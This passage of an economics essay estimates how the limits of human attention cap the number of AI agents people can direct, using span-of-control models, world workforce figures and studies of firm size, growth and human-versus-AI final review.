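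Guner and colleagues set γ at 0.802 to match the sizes of American workplaces in 1997. They cite other estimates from 0.8 to 1, although the data behind these may make them too high. The table shows how a manager's output would grow if the same formula applied to tools, starting with ten. The last column is for a manager who can direct at most 100 tools because each takes 1% of the manager's time.

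| Increase in tools per manager | Output with γ = 0.80 | γ = 0.85 | γ = 0.95 | Fixed limit of 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.3 times | 7.1 times | 8.9 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 40 times | 50 times | 79 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 251 times | 355 times | 708 times | 10 times |

In Lucas's model, each additional tool adds less than the one before but always adds something. With a fixed limit of 100 tools, the 101st adds nothing, because nobody has time to answer its questions or approve its work.

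The fixed limit is probably the better guide if every tool needs a person's attention. The estimates of γ come from firms that employ people, and a firm that grows to 10,000 employees at a span of 8 also gains more than a thousand managers. The exponent therefore measures the losses that remain despite the extra human attention. Adding a thousand tools adds no human attention, so applying γ = 0.85 to one person's tools is probably far too optimistic. That value might be more accurate if people only set broad goals and the tools rarely needed attention.

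Using a single exponent for every firm is also too simple. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* (2024) uses data from thirteen countries to estimate how much a firm's output rises when it increases all its inputs. Within an industry, this response is eight percentage points higher for the largest 5% of firms than for the smaller half. If the exponent were therefore 0.88 instead of 0.80, a thousandfold increase in resources would multiply output by 437 instead of 251.

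The whole difference comes from the materials and services that firms buy. Output generally responds less to labor and capital in larger firms. Large firms may therefore grow well partly because they leave more work to suppliers, as Coase's argument suggests, and less because their managers can handle more people.

Guner and colleagues also use their model to estimate how much output an economy loses when firms are kept small. A tax on capital at large workplaces that reduced average workplace size by 20% would lower long-run output by about 8%. The number of workplaces would rise by 23.5%, so nearly everyone would still have a job, but more people would work for less talented managers and with less capital.

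An economy can thus offset much of a limit on firm size by starting more firms. This could not offset a limit on tool span, because if everyone already directs as many tools as they can, a new firm has to take its people from an existing one.

### Who would direct the largest fleets

In Lucas's model, small differences in talent lead to large differences in firm size. With γ = 0.85, a manager who gets 10% more output from the same workers runs a firm that is 89% larger.

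Sherwin Rosen added a chain of command to this kind of model in 1982. A talented person at the top makes everyone below more productive, so their talent is worth more in a larger organization. If a leader's better decisions make every tool 1% more productive, they add a tenth of one tool's output in an organization with ten tools, and the output of 1,000 tools in an organization with 100,000. Large organizations can therefore pay the most for the best leaders, and both firm sizes and pay become more unequal than ability.

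American workplaces are very unequal in size. In the data that Guner and colleagues use, only 2.6% have 100 or more employees, but these employ about 45% of all workers. To reproduce this distribution, they had to add a small group of extraordinarily talented managers to their model, about one person in 700. They inferred the managers' talent from the size of the workplaces, so the model's fit is not independent evidence that talent explains size.

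However, a brilliant supervisor has no more hours in the day than an average one, so if each exception takes both of them five minutes, they can handle the same number. A fixed tool span would therefore spread front-line supervision over many people, even if a few leaders set goals for most of the fleet.

Layers of AI supervisors could also concentrate front-line supervision in fewer people. If filtering let each front-line person direct 1,000 tools, 18 million people, including the human managers, could direct nearly 16 billion tools. Those people would be about half a percent of the world's workers, and Rosen's reasoning suggests that firms would compete fiercely for the best of them.

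### How many tools the world could direct

UN News (2026) reports a projection of 186 million unemployed people this year and an unemployment rate of 4.9%, which imply that about 3.6 billion people have jobs. With a span of control of 8, seven eighths of these workers, or 3.15 billion, would be on the front line and could direct tools.

| Tool span (T) | Tools if every worker takes part | Tools if one worker in ten takes part |
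|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 50 | 160 billion | 16 billion |
| 500 | 1.6 trillion | 160 billion |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic. A nurse or a bricklayer has little time to supervise AI during a shift, and many of the nearly 300 million workers who live on less than $3 a day are unlikely to have access to it.

Even so, sixteen billion agents would be enough for 1.6 million projects the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. At that run's price of about $7 per agent-hour, using them all for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would cost about $220 trillion, nearly twice the world's annual output. At such prices, the world would run out of computing power long before it ran out of human attention, though that could reverse as AI gets cheaper.

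Attention may become scarce much earlier in particular fields, because people outside a field cannot readily replace those who know it. If only 100,000 people can judge a kind of work, a tool span of 50 allows at most five million tools to do it. The world's billions of other workers do not raise that limit unless some learn the field, which may take years.

The size of the fleet also depends on what counts as human direction. The next table applies the earlier time budget, with agents that take 60 actions an hour, to the whole world over an eight-hour day. The only change is that approving an action takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, because consequential actions need closer review.

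| What people do | Actions per person per day | Tool span | World fleet if every worker takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 480 | 1 | 3.2 billion |
| Handle exceptions | 4,800 | 10 | 32 billion |
| Set goals and audit | 11,520 | 24 | 76 billion |

Faster agents would make these differences much larger. If agents worked 50 times as fast, the world's workers could still approve only about 1.5 trillion actions a day, which would keep just 63 million agents busy. If they instead set goals and audited results, they could still direct 76 billion agents, provided that the audits took no longer. The loosest form of direction would then allow 1,200 times as many agents as the strictest, instead of 24 times.

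A law that required a person to approve every action would therefore become more restrictive each time AI got faster, even if its text stayed the same.

### Level and growth

A limit on the number of tools does not necessarily limit economic growth. The output of a human-directed AI economy is

output = front-line people × tool span × value per tool,

where the value per tool is what an average tool produces in a year. For small changes, the growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of these three numbers.

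If the tool span rises from 5 to 50 over 20 years, that alone adds about 12 percentage points to annual growth. If the span then stays at 50, this source of growth disappears, but output remains ten times as high as it would otherwise have been. Output can keep growing if each tool produces more valuable work every year.

Global output per worker grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. If the value per tool grew at that rate and nothing else changed, output would double every 41 years, compared with about every seven years at 10% annual growth.

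A rule that kept the tool span at 5 instead of 50 would make output a tenth as large at any given time, equivalent to a delay of 137 years at 1.7% growth or 24 years at 10%. But the restricted economy would grow as fast as the other one once both tool spans had stopped rising.

Guner and colleagues' model works the same way. The exponent γ limits every manager, and the share of people who manage stays constant, yet output per person grows by 2.55% a year, as it did in American business from 1960 to 2000. Technology improves by about 1.7% a year, and additional capital accounts for the rest of the growth. But the model assumes that technology improves, so it cannot show that improvement would continue if people had to direct all the research.

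Output has sometimes grown enormously without taking up much more human attention. Klein and Wieczorek mention the messaging company WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, or about eight million users per employee. The company could add users without making a separate decision about each one.

Growth would slow if more valuable work needed proportionately more human decisions. For example, a research program might consist of steps that each build on the last and take 90 hours of tool work followed by ten hours of human decisions. If the tools double in speed every year, the program moves 82% faster after one year. The gain falls to 22% in the fifth year and 1.7% in the ninth. The program can never move more than ten times as fast as it did at the start, because each step still takes ten hours of human decisions.

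The program could still produce more value if each step achieved more. In the long run, the amount of value that depends on one human decision matters most, and it varies greatly between kinds of work. Deciding whether to release software may take no longer for a billion users than for a thousand, but approving a billion individual prescriptions takes a million times as long as approving a thousand.

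Much of the growth in value per tool would come from research. Hadfield and Koh note that modern growth models predict explosive growth from AI-driven research unless the returns to research fall steeply. In the usual version of this argument, AI researchers make discoveries that pay for more AI researchers. A fixed tool span would stop their number from growing faster than the number of people directing them. Growth might still speed up, because better AI could help invent even better AI, but the speedup would have to come from the quality of the AI researchers.

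### What a final human decision adds

In the discussion so far, human decisions have at least done no harm. Hadfield and Koh ask how much efficiency an economy would lose if people always had to make the final decision, and they describe a model by Zhong that helps answer this. In the model, several decision makers handle a case in turn, and each may correct a mistake or introduce a new one. When there are only two options and one is known to be right, the best order depends on each decision maker's chance of correcting a mistake divided by their chance of introducing one. Whoever has the highest ratio should go last.

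Suppose a person corrects half of the wrong answers they see and spoils 2% of the right ones, for a score of 25. An AI reviewer corrects 60% and spoils 1%, for a score of 60. The table shows the share of final answers that are wrong.

| Order of review | First answers 90% right | First answers 98% right |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then AI | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AI, then person | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| AI only | 4.9% | 1.8% |

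With weaker first answers, the person is useful in either position, and requiring people to decide last raises the error rate from 3.7% to 4.4%. With better first answers, the person makes the result worse in either position, especially when going last, because most of the answers they could change are already right.

Hadfield and Koh cite some evidence that this already happens. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, leaving decisions entirely to AI gave better results than combining people and AI. One fact-checking experiment is little evidence about other work, especially decisions about what a firm should try to achieve, which have no known right answer for a person to override. Still, the result suggests that an economy should use its human attention for such decisions rather than for confirming facts that AI already gets right.

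### Larger firms or smaller ones

Economists disagree about whether AI will make firms larger or smaller. Hadfield and Koh emphasize the case for larger ones. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that firms have a strong incentive to grow because they may gain a monopoly. Most explanations of why they stop growing rely on human weaknesses. People can't pass on everything they know, and they may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can at least try to build them not to shirk.

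AI could also give large firms new advantages. The more work a firm's agents do, the more data it has for training them, and it can copy each improvement to every agent. Agents that learn one business may also do well in another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organizational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few very large firms that operate in many industries. Hadfield and Koh do not assume that this would hurt consumers, since a large firm may still face competition.

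Klein and Wieczorek expect the opposite in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software. AI makes it cheaper both to manage work internally and to buy it from other firms, so the outcome depends on which cost falls more. A firm that does everything itself has to keep its systems up to date in every field, whereas a specialist can spread the cost of updating one system over hundreds of clients. They therefore predict many small specialists, connected by a few very large companies that route and check their work. They expect large integrated firms to survive where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing.

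Reusable tests can limit the cost of checking each agent's own work, but checking that the agents' work fits together may require comparing every pair. Suppose, for illustration, that these two kinds of checking cost 2 and 1.6 units for a task with four agents. With 16 agents, the first might only double to 4, while the second rises sixteenfold to 25.6, so the total cost of checking rises about eightfold. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their small specialists would not do well on such tasks, which include financial settlement and safety-critical control systems.

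Neither forecast has been tested on firms that rely mainly on AI agents, and both would change if people had to direct every tool. Hadfield and Koh's giant firms would again depend on human communication. A firm with a billion tools would need about 114 million people at a tool span of 10, and those people would be as hard to manage as any others. Klein and Wieczorek's specialists would need people to check what they buy from each other, and a single firm might save that time.

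The size of firms could therefore affect the tool span. If 1,000 small firms each spend an hour checking the same supplier's agent, they use 1,000 hours of human attention. A single large firm, or an independent inspector they all trust, could spend 50 hours on a much more thorough check and leave 950 hours for other work.

Shared checks also carry a risk, because if the inspector misses a fault, all 1,000 firms will have it. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes throughout an economy. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall in share prices that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. If each firm does its own checks, attention is wasted on ordinary faults, but there are more chances to notice one that could affect everybody.
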